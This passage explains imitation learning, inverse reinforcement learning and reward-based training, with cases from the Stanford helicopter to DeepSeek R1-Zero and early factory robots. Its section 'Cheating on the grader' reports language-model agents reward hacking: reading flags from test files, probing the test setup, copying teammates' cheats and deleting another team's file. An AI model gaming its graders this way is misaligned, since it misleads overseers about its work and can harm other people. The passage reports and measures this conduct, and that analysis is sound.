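
If every reward in R is zero, the left side is zero and the condition holds. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introduction to the subject, explains that a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, since no behaviour can score better than any other. Such a reward fits any demonstration but is useless for choosing an action. Doubling a reward that satisfies the condition, or adding two such rewards together, gives another that satisfies it. Adding a potential-based bonus also produces more solutions because it doesn't change the best policy, so we can't tell from behaviour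 alone whether the expert's reward included one.

Ng and Russell suggest choosing, from all the rewards that fit the expert's behaviour, one that makes the expert's policy beat the alternatives by as much as possible. This excludes a reward of zero everywhere, and a standard linear program can find the answer. The method is a reasonable way to break the tie, but they call it a heuristic, and it adds no evidence about what the expert wanted. If the demonstrations are consistent with both filling the shelf and clearing the table, it may produce the wrong goal.

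Cao, Cohen and Szpruch stress that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward. They find that it can be identified when the expert chooses with some randomness and picks worse actions less often, so the designer can infer from the frequencies how much worse those actions are. The designer also needs to see the expert pursue the same reward with two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. The bowl on the table is a simple example of using different environments.

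### Matching the expert without finding the reward

Abbeel and Ng's solution is to stop trying to recover the true reward. They assume that it is a weighted sum of known *features*, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that describe a state, such as whether the car is in the right lane or has just hit another car:

R(s) = w · φ(s)

The vector φ(s) holds the features, and w holds their unknown weights. A policy's *feature expectations*, μ(π), are the average discounted totals of each feature under that policy. Because the reward is a weighted sum of the features, the policy's expected total reward is w · μ(π). If a learner spends as much time in each lane as the expert and has as many collisions, it gets the same expected total whatever the weights are. If its feature expectations are within a distance ε of the expert's, its expected total is within ε of the expert's total for any weights whose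 absolute values sum to at most 1.

The algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy and repeats a short cycle:

1. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
2. If that margin is no more than ε, stop.
3. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection and repeat.

At the end, the designer can look through the collection and choose a policy, or have the program pick policies at random with probabilities that bring the average close to the expert's. Abbeel and Ng prove that the cycle ends after a limited number of rounds. They also state that the final weights need not be the expert's.

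They tested this on a 128-by-128 grid with hidden rewards in a few of its 64 regions. The method approached the expert's performance after only a few recorded routes. A simple copier, which repeated the expert's action in squares where it had seen one and moved at random elsewhere, needed far more routes. However, the test favoured inference, because the hidden reward really was a weighted sum of the features and the learner didn't have to discover how the grid worked.

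In a driving simulator, one of the researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, some deliberately bad. Fifteen features described the car's situation, five for its position across the road and ten for its distance to the nearest car in its lane. In the "nice" style, the demonstrator and the learned policy both spent 60% of the time in the right lane. The demonstrator never crashed, and the policy almost never did. In the "nasty" style, where the aim was to hit as many cars as possible, the demonstrator was colliding with another car 11.7% of the time and the learned policy 13.3%.

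Two minutes is far less data than the theory asks for. To come within ε of the expert's total with probability 1 − δ, the proof shows that this many demonstrations are enough:

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

where k is the number of features. With 15 features, an error of a tenth of the largest possible total and 95% confidence, that comes to about 19,000 demonstrations. The formula is a worst-case bound, so the good results don't contradict it, but it can't be the reason why one recording was enough.

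The fifth driving style shows that the method can copy a driver's behaviour without identifying the driver's preferences. The demonstrator stayed in the middle lane and ignored all other cars, which led to collisions. The learned policy copied this well, but its reward gave collisions a small positive weight (+0.0094). A driver who doesn't care about crashes and one who mildly enjoys them can produce the same two minutes of driving, but they would behave differently on a road where crashing required a detour.

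The guarantee also depends on the list of features, which the designer still has to write. Lecture slides from the University of Washington (2020) describe a real version of the cup problem, in which a robot arm had to hold a cup upright without moving it over electronics. The system used about 95 features, including distances to objects, the orientation of the gripper and whether an object was electronic. Without the last feature, the arm could have learned to avoid one particular laptop, or everything on the table, but not electronics in general. The loss in performance is at most proportional to the part of the true reward that the features miss, so small omissions do limited damage. But a designer who forgets electronics when writing a reward could just as easily leave them off the feature list.

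### The Stanford helicopter

In a tic-toc, a stunt helicopter hangs tail-down and swings quickly back and forth in place, like an upside-down clock pendulum. *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning* (Abbeel, Coates and Ng, 2010) describes teaching a radio-controlled helicopter weighing about five kilograms to fly this and many other stunts. It is one of the best cases for teaching by demonstration, although the team still wrote a reward.

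To fly a stunt, a helicopter's flight computer needs a target path, meaning the helicopter's position, orientation and speeds at every moment. The path has to look like the stunt, and the helicopter has to be physically able to fly it. During a stunt called the tic-toc, the pitch, thrust, height and sideways motion all affect one another, and no textbook model accurately predicts how a particular helicopter will respond. Paths written by hand produced flips and rolls at the level of a novice pilot, and repeatedly failed for the tic-toc.

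The weights in the reward had also been hard to choose. In *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight* (2006), Abbeel, Coates and colleagues describe an earlier controller whose reward had 24 features, including errors in position and orientation, the size of the control inputs and how abruptly those inputs changed. They tried to find the weights by applying Abbeel and Ng's algorithm to a pilot's flight, but the weights it produced along the way were often unsafe to fly. The algorithm is proven to end up close to the expert, but that doesn't guarantee the helicopter will survive the intermediate policies. They ended up adjusting the weights by hand wherever the computer's flying differed most from the pilot's. For example, the first flip controller wobbled and the pilot did not, so they increased the penalty for abrupt changes in the control inputs.

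*Stanford's 'autonomous' helicopters teach themselves to fly* (2008), a press release, reports that the researchers found even the goal difficult to define. They settled on defining flying well as whatever an expert pilot does at an airshow, and recorded every movement of the helicopter while Garett Oku and other pilots flew it at their request.

The team used twenty minutes of recorded general flying to build a rough model of how the helicopter responds to its controls, which they could reuse for every stunt. For each new stunt or airshow, they collected about ten demonstrations and typically used the best five or so to work out the target path. They also used these flights to correct the rough model near that path, where its predictions of vertical acceleration could be wrong by up to three times the acceleration of gravity.

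Abbeel and colleagues assumed that the pilot intended one path and that each recording was a version of it with random errors, a slow drift in position and some stretching or squeezing in time. Their algorithm alternates between lining up the recordings and estimating the path that best accounts for all of them, given the model of the helicopter. Averaging five flights would not have worked, because the pilot reaches each point of the stunt at a slightly different time on each attempt, and the average of several flyable paths may not be flyable. The team also added some facts the expert could put into words, for instance that a tic-toc should stay in one place and a loop should lie in a vertical plane.

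Once this path was available, the reward was easy to write because it only had to penalise departures from it. A fairly wide range of rewards worked well, probably because the path was so close to one the helicopter could actually fly. Hand-written paths were often not that close. The demonstrations provided the part of the reward that nobody had managed to write, and the rest was still written by hand.

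The correspondence problem hardly arose, because Oku and the computer flew the same kind of aircraft with the same four controls. The computer even sent its commands through Oku's transmitter. Oku could also perform the stunts, which few people can. A household robot learning from an ordinary person would seldom have both advantages.

The helicopter flew the tic-toc successfully on its first attempt with the learned path. On its first run through an airshow of about a dozen manoeuvres, its typical distance from the target path (the root-mean-square error) was 3.29 metres. After the team used data from the computer's own flights to improve the model, the error fell to 1.75 metres. The expert pilot agreed that the computer flew better than he had in his demonstrations. Teaching a new manoeuvre took less than an hour.

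For landing with the engine off, the same team used demonstrations only where they needed them. In the first phase, the helicopter glides down steadily, so they wrote the target as a few numbers based on the pilot's typical glides: 8 metres per second forwards, 5 downwards and a rotor speed of 1,150 revolutions per minute. The target for the last half-metre was also simple, with the helicopter level and still. Between those phases, the helicopter has to slow to a gentle stop just above the ground, which requires a complicated path, so they used the pilot's best demonstration, slowed down so that it ended with no forward speed. All 25 test landings were gentle and caused no damage.

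The helicopter's ability to cope with wind came from its controller rather than from the recordings. The controller measured the helicopter's state and recalculated its commands 20 times a second, planning two seconds ahead. Simply replaying the pilot's joystick movements would have been "doomed to failure" because of gusts, according to the press release. During one tic-toc on a windy day, the helicopter drifted so far off position that it had to turn 90 degrees to get back, but it still completed the stunt. The controller could not have steered around a tree, however, because the target path contains no information about obstacles.

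New stunts generally required new demonstrations. The one exception was a manoeuvre called chaos, in which the helicopter flips over and over in place while spinning rapidly about its vertical axis. The team used only demonstrations of ordinary flips, redesigned the controller to handle the spin separately, and set the spin by hand to 320 degrees a second. This worked because the engineers knew that tilting the rotor was the essential part of a flip and that the nose could point in any direction. The pilot's recordings contained both motions, with nothing to indicate which one mattered.

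## Tasks for which a reward works better than demonstrations

The helicopter team used demonstrations because nobody could write down the path of a tic-toc. Nobody can write down how to play the board game Go well either, but a short program can count the territory at the end and determine the winner. This gives the designer a correct reward from the start, so the first premise of the argument for demonstrations is false for Go. In general, a reward tends to work better when a machine can check success easily and reliably and the learner can make many attempts.

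Many robots can't attempt a task very often. Welte and Rayyes (2025), in *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation*, point out that frequent random attempts in the real world can be dangerous and expensive, which makes imitation attractive because it needs less data. Learning from a reward also requires some attempts to succeed, and the cup arm almost never succeeds by moving randomly, even if it is easy to check where the cup is.

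### The demonstrator's ceiling

Behavioural cloning treats any departure from the expert's actions as an error, even if it is an improvement. Suppose the person with the joystick moved the cup arm one centimetre per step out of caution, but the arm can safely move two. Doubling the speed would cut the attempt from 80 steps to 45 and raise its total reward from 9.21 to 9.56. Reinforcement learning would therefore favour the faster movement if the arm happened to try it, whereas more training by behavioural cloning would slow the arm down again.

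The expert's skill isn't an exact limit on the learner's, because a learner can average out the expert's random mistakes. The Stanford helicopter flew better than its pilot, but it also used a reward rather than only copying him.

Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, worked out a condition under which a learner that infers a reward is sure to beat its teacher:

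J\* − J_D > d + 2e / (1 − γ)

The left side is the gap between the best possible total reward, J\*, and the average total of the demonstrations, J_D. On the right side, e is the largest error in the inferred reward for any state, and d measures how far the learned policy's feature expectations are from those of the best policy. The guarantee applies only when the teacher's shortfall is larger than the learner's combined errors. With γ = 0.99 and e = 0.01, the last term is 2. If the reward for each state lies between 0 and 1, totals can reach 100, so the learner is guaranteed to beat a teacher who falls more than two points short of the best, provided d is close to zero. With e = 0.5, the last term is 100, so the guarantee never applies.

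A poor demonstrator is thus easier to beat, but a reward inferred from poor demonstrations is also more likely to be wrong. Brown and colleagues get around this by deliberately making the demonstrations worse. Their method clones the demonstrator, adds increasing amounts of random noise to the cloned policy, and ranks the attempts without human judgement by assuming that noisier ones are worse. It then fits a reward that scores the less noisy attempts higher, and trains a new policy on that reward. On simulated robots and Atari games, the new policy could do significantly better than the demonstrator. However, the last stage is still reinforcement learning, which requires many attempts.

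### Learning from checkable results

AlphaGo first learned from human games, but its successor AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind reported in 2017, used none. It began with random moves and played against itself, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

DeepMind also ran a fairly direct test of the ceiling by training the same kind of network on human games. That network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught player overtook it in playing strength within a day. Go avoids the problem of rare success because one side wins every game, even when a beginner plays against itself.

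Mathematics problems with known answers are almost as easy to check. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a language model that learned to reason through such problems without worked solutions to copy. Simple rules rewarded the model for getting the final answer right, writing programs that passed their tests, and putting its reasoning in the required format. On a 2024 American mathematics competition for school students, the share of problems it solved on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

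The training method compares a model's answers with one another. For each problem the model writes a group of answers, and each answer i gets an *advantage*

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose the model writes 16 answers, four of them are right, and each right answer gets a reward of 1. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem.

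DeepSeek's researchers left out worked solutions because they expected human reasoning to limit what the model would try and how well it could do. They also avoided using a neural network to judge answers, since a model can learn to exploit the network's mistakes. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which started from nothing, R1-Zero started from a model that had learned to predict enormous amounts of mostly human text, which is itself a form of imitation. That is why it could already solve 15.6% of the problems, so some of its early attempts earned a reward.

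DeepSeek added several thousand examples when training its next model, R1, because R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages. The reward worked for correct answers, which a rule could check, but it did not penalise either of these problems. The examples helped with both and also made early training more stable.

Developers have since made this kind of training a standard part of building language models. As of 2026, the models also work as agents that run commands, edit files and search the web. Developers can therefore train and test them on whole jobs, but the models also have many more ways to get a passing grade.

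### Cheating on the grader

A program that checks results is a hand-written reward function, and a learner can exploit it as the boat in CoastRunners exploited the game's score. With language models, this is usually called *reward hacking*. Suppose a grader runs a sorting program on three lists and gives one point if all three come out in order. A program that only stores the three sorted lists earns the point, although it can't sort a fourth. Using new random lists each time prevents this, unless the agent can find and change the grader's files.

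Comparing answers within a group can reward such a cheat especially strongly. If one of 16 answers passes by cheating and the other 15 fail, the cheating answer gets an advantage of +3.87, more than twice what each of the four honest answers received in the earlier example. Training therefore pushes the model towards cheating most strongly on problems it can't yet solve honestly.

A cybersecurity test shows how far cheating can distort a score. The model must break into a system and find a hidden piece of text, called a flag, and the grader checks only whether the flag is correct. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models on 23 tasks with three prompts and audited all 1,518 attempts. With the ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, such as looking up published solutions or reading the flag from the test's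 own files. Counting only passes without cheating, the success rate was 26.1%.

Telling the models not to cheat reduced cheating but didn't stop it. The strictest prompt in effect added a rule to the specification by listing forbidden actions and warning that cheating meant automatic failure. It cut the overall cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more when warned. The cheating also shifted from web searches to probing the test's infrastructure.

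Models differ widely in how often they cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate of the 20 models, at 62.8%, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store and deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

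Small differences in this ranking mean little, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 4.1%, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be noise, so frequent cheating can't be an unavoidable result of training on rewards. These figures come from finished models, so they don't measure how often the models cheated during training, when a successful cheat would have earned a reward and become more common. Faisal also mentions Anthropic research from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave more seriously.

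An accepted cheat can also spread without further training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. When agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was any teammate's work to see. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. The teammate's work served as a demonstration, and most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected".

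Designers can refuse to reward cheating, but then they need a second grader to detect it. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses a language model to read the full record of an agent's reasoning and actions and look for cheating, defined as anything that breaks an explicit rule or goes beyond the permitted scope of the task. The institute checked this monitor against cheats that people had found, but still treats its counts as lower bounds because it may miss some. Go hardly has this problem, because a player who can only place stones cannot tamper with the scoring.

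### Rewards written by language models

If a reward function is hard for people to write, a language model might be able to write it. Eureka, a 2023 system from researchers at NVIDIA and several universities, was the best-known early attempt. It gave a language model the code of a simulated environment and a description of the task, and the model wrote a batch of candidate reward functions. Eureka trained a policy on each, measured how well each policy did the task, and gave the results to the model, which wrote an improved batch. Its rewards beat those written by human experts on 83% of the 29 simulated tasks tested.

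This removes much of the work, including the trial and error over shaped rewards that so many people in Booth and colleagues' study failed at. But Eureka chose among its candidates using a separate, human-written measure of success. Such a measure is easier to write than a full reward because it only has to judge the finished behaviour, not guide a learner towards it. For the cup, "standing on the shelf, unbroken" would do. But a mistake in the measure can affect which reward function the system keeps.

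In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a simulated robot pressed painfully hard on a patient's arm but still scored well on the benchmark. If a language model revised rewards to raise that score, the score would give it no signal to reduce the force. The designer still has to define success, which is easier than writing the reward, but a mistake there can do just as much damage.

Chen and Gombolay (2024), in *ELEMENTAL*, object to Eureka's approach on different grounds. People have preferences that they never put into words, and language models are not particularly good at deciding how much each part of a reward should count. ELEMENTAL therefore splits the job. The model gets the code, a description and pictures of a demonstration, and writes only the list of features, as a short program. Inverse reinforcement learning then sets the weights. In each round, the change to the weights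 is proportional to

(feature totals in the demonstrations) − (feature totals under the current policy)

For example, if the demonstrator keeps the gripper upright more than the robot does, the weight on being upright increases. After training, the system shows the language model where the totals still differ, so the model can revise the features.

ELEMENTAL's success was 42.3% better than earlier methods' on a set of standard simulated tasks, and it generalised 41.3% better to altered versions of those tasks. It uses the demonstration instead of a success test to improve the reward. But this again requires someone who can perform the task, and matching the demonstrator's features pulls the robot towards the demonstrator's level of skill.

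### Imitation followed by reinforcement learning

Success at a robot task is often easy to judge, but the robot can't make enough attempts to learn from a reward alone. A person can see at a glance whether a robot has folded a shirt, but no robot can make ten million failed attempts at folding one. A common solution is to train the robot on demonstrations until it succeeds fairly often, then improve it with a reward. Popov and colleagues did something similar when they let a competent controller start each attempt at stacking bricks.

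The company Physical Intelligence has applied this to large vision-language-action models. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that trained first on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots, and then on demonstrations of one job, such as making espresso. The model then practised the job, and a person labelled each attempt as a success or a failure and sometimes took over to correct a mistake.

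The robot can't simply copy its own practice attempts, because, as Physical Intelligence explains, it would learn to repeat its mistakes. It has to know which parts were good. The reward is −1 for every step, 0 for a successful finish and a large penalty for a failed one. A second network learns to predict the total still to come, which for an attempt that succeeds is minus the number of steps left. Suppose this network predicts 60 more steps for a robot reaching for a cup, and ten steps later it predicts 45. The robot has used ten steps to get 15 steps closer, so its advantage is

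−10 + (−45) − (−60) = +5

If it had knocked the cup over and the new prediction were 90, the advantage would be −40.

The system then trains the main model on all the data, good and bad, with a short text label indicating whether each action's advantage was above a threshold. Human corrections always get the positive label. When the robot is in use, the system gives the model the positive label, and the model produces the kind of action that had that label in training. Training is still supervised, as in behavioural cloning, but the labels add information from the reward that a plain recording lacks.

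Practice more than doubled the model's hourly rate of successfully making espresso and folding a varied set of laundry, compared with demonstrations alone. It also cut the failure rate on both tasks by about half. The final success rate was above 90% on every task except the varied laundry.

Not all of this gain came from the reward, because some of the new data were human corrections, which are a kind of demonstration. Folding T-shirts and shorts is a cleaner test, since the team used no corrections. After two rounds of 300 attempts each, the robots folded 50% more items per hour. In a stricter version, a T-shirt counted only if its collar ended up centred and facing upwards, and each shirt started in a position from which the original policy often got this wrong. Two rounds of 600 attempts, again without corrections, brought success to 97%. In box assembly, however, output dropped after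 the first round of practice and doubled only after the second.

*RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026), the company's successor to this method, has the robot practise only the hardest few seconds of a job. It leaves the large model unchanged and adds two much smaller networks that can learn within hours. One edits the large model's proposed movement, and the other estimates how likely the edited movement is to lead to success. The reward is 1 if a human supervisor judges the attempt a success and 0 if not. Training penalises edits that go far from the proposal, so the robot explores near behaviour that already works some of the time. Training also occasionally hides the proposal from the editing network, which might otherwise learn just to copy it.

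On a task that involves driving a tiny screw, where the screwdriver has to line up to within a fraction of a millimetre, success rose from 20% to 65%. The clearest evidence about the demonstrator's ceiling comes from plugging in an Ethernet cable. Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) gives the median time for each way of doing it:

| | Median length of the insertion, in time steps |
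|---|---|
| Large model before practice | 228 |
| Person operating the robot | 146 |
| After practice with a reward | 66 |

After practice, half of the robot's attempts were faster than every human demonstration in the data. The practice used 15 minutes of robot data and took two hours including resets and other overhead. The demonstrations were fairly easy to beat, since people gave them by remote control and might have been faster with their bare hands. But training a policy only to copy those demonstrations would not have rewarded it for going faster than they did.

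Behaviour that a robot discovers through practice can also be used as training data for imitation. Physical Intelligence trained π0.7, a general model released in April 2026, on human data and on episodes recorded while earlier policies ran on their own. Mixing these without descriptions gave poor results, so the team labelled each episode with how it went, for example how long it took, so that a user can later ask for a fast one. Without any extra training for the task, π0.7 operated an espresso machine about as well as models that had practised it with a reward.

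## How early factory robots replayed recorded motions

Decades ago, factories taught robots by demonstration without training a model. In this method, called *teach and playback*, a worker moved the arm through the job once, the machine stored the positions, and the arm repeated them in the same order for as long as the job lasted.

### Teaching a robot by moving it

Lozano-Perez (1983), in *Robot Programming*, describes this method, also called *guiding*, as the earliest and most widespread way to program a robot. The procedure is short:

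1. Move the arm to a position that the job requires.
2. Record the coordinates of its joints.
3. If something has to happen there, such as closing the gripper or starting a welding gun, add a signal for it.
4. Move to the next position and repeat until the job is complete.

The controller runs the program by moving the joints through the recorded coordinates in order and sending the signals along the way. The cup task would need about five positions: in front of the cup, around it, up at shelf height, over the shelf, and down on the shelf. A signal at the second position closes the fingers, and one at the fifth opens them. For an arm with six joints, the whole program is 30 numbers and two signals. It has no loops, conditions or calculations, so a controller can run it without a general-purpose computer. Guiding was therefore widely used for years before computers became cheap enough to put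 in industrial robots.

Programmers usually move a large arm with a *teach pendant*, a hand-held box of buttons connected to the controller. According to *Human-Machine Interfaces in Industrial Robotics* (Parsons and Mavor, 1988), a survey of robot makers for the US Army, the programmer has to carry the pendant into the space where the arm moves, because lining up a tool precisely requires a close view. When the tool is in the right place and at the right angle, the programmer presses a RECORD button.

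Early pendants moved one joint at a time, which made it hard to guide the arm. To lift a cup straight up, a jointed arm has to turn its shoulder, elbow and wrist together in changing proportions. Corwin, Hohn and Tarvin (1975), in *Method and apparatus for programming a computer operated robot arm*, complain that this takes "a very unnatural thought process". Their patent, for the machine-tool company Cincinnati Milacron, describes buttons that move the hand up, down, in, out, left and right while a computer works out how each joint must move.

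A worker with a pendant records only a few positions, and the controller fills in the path between them. It might move each joint independently or move the hand in a straight line. If one position is in front of the shelf and the next is above it, a straight line between them may run through the shelf's edge. Workers usually record extra points to lead the arm around the obstacle. However, some controllers round off the corners at these points to keep the arm moving fast. Lozano-Perez notes that the path then depends on the speed, so a program can clear the shelf in a slow test and hit it in production.

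A spray-painting robot needs the entire path recorded, because the gun sprays all the way along it. The worker moves the arm through the motion by hand while the controller records closely spaced positions at fixed time intervals. At 50 positions a second, an eight-second stroke would take up 400 positions, and playback would reproduce the worker's timing as well as the route. This is practical only if the arm is easy to push. Corwin and colleagues rejected the method for their heavy arm, which would have needed elaborate counterweights or a special control system just for teaching. Parsons and Mavor mention that painting robots can instead be taught with a light substitute arm.

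### From Devol's patent to the painting robots

In the early 1950s, most automatic machines for moving goods got their motions from cams, shaped metal parts that push a mechanism through one fixed cycle. A different job required different cams. In 1954, the American inventor George Devol applied for a patent on a machine that stored its motions as magnetic marks, which a factory could erase and record again. The patent, *Programmed article transfer*, describes a gripping head that moves cartons from a pallet to a conveyor belt.

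The machine measures its position with a row of thin iron strips along the line of travel. Each strip has a different pattern of notches that stands for a number, and a sensor that moves with the head reads the strip it is passing. To teach the machine, an operator moves the head to a position and records its number on a magnetic drum, together with the direction of travel or the gripper movement for that step. The operator then turns the drum to its next slot and moves the head again. During playback, the head travels in the recorded direction until the number under the sensor matches the number on the drum. Devol warns that overshooting could be disastrous in some jobs, so the machine slows shortly before the match. In one example in the patent, the operator has to teach separate motions for each of nine cartons because each is in a different place.

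Devol and the engineer Joseph Engelberger later founded the company Unimation, whose robot was the Unimate. The first Unimate on an assembly line started work in 1961 at a General Motors plant in Trenton, New Jersey, where it unloaded a die-casting press (The Henry Ford, *Robot, First Unimate Robot Ever Installed on an Assembly Line, 1961*). Wallén (2008), in *The history of the industrial robot*, reports that Unimation charged $18,000 for a machine that cost $65,000 to build, because it wanted a customer to show to others. In 1969 the company installed 26 robots to spot-weld car bodies for General Motors.

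The Unimate had no external sensors and no computer. Brooks (2021) writes in *The Origin of Robot Arm Programming Languages* that it "simply recorded a sequence of positions" and repeated them without making any decisions.

Recording whole paths began at Trallfa, a small Norwegian company that painted wheelbarrows. Trallfa had trouble finding painters, according to *Success story* (Marshall and Bredin, 2008), an article in the magazine of ABB, the robot maker that later absorbed Trallfa's robot business. The job also exposed workers to harmful solvents. Trallfa found that nobody sold a robot that could do it, so it had the engineer Ole Molaug develop one. Marshall and Bredin date this to 1966, while Andreassen, in *A robotic success from Jæren*, an article from Norway's national technology museum, writes that the first prototype was finished in 1967. An experienced painter made the movements,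 and the robot followed along and recorded them on magnetic tape. The tape captured details that would have been hard to write down, such as how fast to sweep the spray gun.

Trallfa sold its first painting robot in 1969 to Gustavsberg, a Swedish maker of bathtubs, which used it for 20 years. A later model painted the heads of first-aid training dummies for more than 32,000 hours. Replay can therefore be very reliable when the job doesn't change, and few learned policies have run that long on one job.

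### Stored positions and motor commands

It is easy to get the wrong idea of what these machines stored. Assembly Magazine, for instance, describes the first Unimate as obeying "step-by-step commands stored on a magnetic drum", which could mean instructions to the motors. But Devol's drum held position numbers, Brooks describes the Unimate's memory as a list of positions, and Corwin and colleagues write that playback systems record position signals while a worker moves the arm. The motor commands came from a *servo*, a control circuit that compares the recorded position with the measured one and drives the joint to reduce the difference. In its simplest form, the command is

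u = K(q̄ − q)

where q̄ is the recorded joint angle, q is the angle now, and K sets how hard the motor responds. With K = 2, a shoulder at 30 degrees that should be at 40 gets a command of 20. When it reaches 39 degrees, the command has fallen to 2.

The difference matters because the same motor command doesn't always produce the same movement. An arm needs more force to lift a heavy casting than a light one, so if it replayed the exact force it had used for the light casting, the heavy one would end up too low. A servo detects that the arm is lagging behind and pushes harder. Replaying positions is therefore much more robust than replaying raw commands, although, as with the cup arm, the feedback covers only the robot's own joints and not the part.

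The signals to the gripper or the welding gun, by contrast, were commands. In the basic method, the controller sent them at the recorded step even if there was nothing to grip or weld.

### Arranging the factory around the recording

According to Lozano-Perez, the vast majority of industrial robots in 1983 used position control without significant external sensing, so engineers designed the surroundings to remove every important source of uncertainty. Feeders delivered each part to a known position, and special devices compensated for the remaining error when the robot gripped or joined parts. A die-casting press suits this arrangement especially well because the mould determines where the casting will be.

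The robot also has to stay in exactly the same place relative to the other machines. This became a serious problem when engineers wrote programs in simulation, away from the factory floor. Corwin and colleagues explain that the real machines then had to stand exactly where the simulation put them, which was difficult and expensive. Often nobody could measure the error properly, because the point from which the robot measured its positions was inside the arm. Teaching the robot on site avoids those measurements, since the worker lines up the tool with the real machine by eye. But if someone later moves that machine, the worker has to correct the program.

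Lozano-Perez objects mainly to the cost. Each new application took a large investment in design time and special-purpose equipment, so robots were profitable for only a limited range of jobs. The equipment could also handle almost no change in the product. Devol had promised a machine that could switch quickly between jobs, and re-recording the robot's motions was simple, but its feeders and fixtures could not be switched as quickly. In Lozano-Perez's judgement, this wasted much of the robots' potential versatility.

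Teach and playback was good enough for spot welding, painting and simple handling of materials, but not for inspection or mechanical assembly. A robot that inspects parts has to put good ones in one place and defective ones in another, but a fixed sequence always has the same next step.

Replayed motions fail at assembly because small errors add up. Suppose the arm can be off by 0.5 millimetres, the part's position in its holder by 0.3 and the grip by 0.3. In the worst case, a pin is 1.1 millimetres out of place. If the hole is only 0.1 millimetres wider than the pin, even perfect playback will often press the pin against the rim. People who do this by hand feel the contact and adjust.

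In *Programmable Automatic Assembly System*, a patent that goes back to a 1975 application, Unimation engineers Engelberger, Lindbom and colleagues (1981) give a different explanation for the lack of robots on assembly lines. They argue that people had wrongly assumed a robot would need a camera, and they blame much of the problem on teaching. An operator teaching a robot to push a pin into a slanted hole has to choose exactly the right speed for every joint at once, which they call almost impossible. In their system, a computer calculates the points along the line into the hole and stores them for playback, but all the parts still sit in predetermined locations. They add that each assembly-line worker does one simple task, so replacing every worker with an expensive robot did not pay.

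The shortage of assembly robots in the 1970s was partly due to price and poor teaching tools, so it doesn't prove that replay could not do the work. However, a calculated line only removes the operator's mistakes in steering the pin. It doesn't correct an error in the part's position, and for tight fits that error must be smaller than the gap or something must absorb it. Factories in 1983 typically absorbed it with a springy mounting that let the pin shift sideways as it went in.

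### Waiting, searching and branching

Robot makers found ways to relax these requirements without giving up guiding. The smallest change is to make the robot wait for an on/off signal before it continues. For example, a new part reaching the feeder interrupts a light beam, and the arm starts its recorded grasp. This allows for a part that arrives late, but the part still has to be in the right place.

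To cope with a part in a different place, the robot can move until it touches something and then measure the rest of its motion from there. If q_P is a position recorded during teaching and q_R is a reference point from the same session, the robot goes to

found point + (q_P − q_R)

where all three are positions of the hand in space. The recorded motion keeps its shape but starts from wherever the robot found the object. Later systems locate the object with a camera instead.

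Lozano-Perez works through an example for a robot from the Swedish company ASEA, based on fragments from its manual. The robot picks up parts of different heights from a pallet, takes each to a drilling machine and puts it on another pallet. The worker teaches the grasp with no parts present, using three points in a vertical line. P1 is above the tallest part, P2 is at the height of the shortest one, and P3 is where the fingers should grip that shortest part. The robot then does the following:

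1. Starting at P1 with its fingers closed, it moves down towards P2 until it feels contact.
2. It opens its fingers. (A real program would first raise the arm slightly, a step that Lozano-Perez leaves out for simplicity.)
3. It moves down from the point of contact by the distance between P2 and P3.
4. It closes its fingers.

Suppose P2 is ten centimetres above the pallet and P3 is six. The robot will grip every part four centimetres below its top. It touches a 13-centimetre part at 13 centimetres and grips it at nine, although nobody recorded either height. A robot replaying a plain recording would have gone down to six centimetres regardless of the part's height, and might have driven the gripper into the top of a tall part.

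However, the search measures only height. The worker still has to teach the horizontal position of each part on the pallet, so the program fails if a part has slid a few centimetres sideways, just as the cup arm fails when the cup has moved.

The ASEA program also branches between two routines, one for picking up a part and one for drilling it and putting it down. An on/off flag determines which runs next. If the flag is on, the robot runs the pickup routine, which turns the flag off. The next time the program checks the flag, it jumps to the drilling routine, which turns the flag back on. This saves the worker from teaching the same gripping motion again for every part. But the flag only tracks the program's place in the sequence, so if a part slips out of the gripper on the way to the drill, the robot still goes through the drilling and delivery motions with an empty gripper. Guiding systems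 of this kind could also branch on an external signal, so a switch that detected an empty gripper could have sent the robot back for another try, but somebody would have had to foresee the problem and install the switch.

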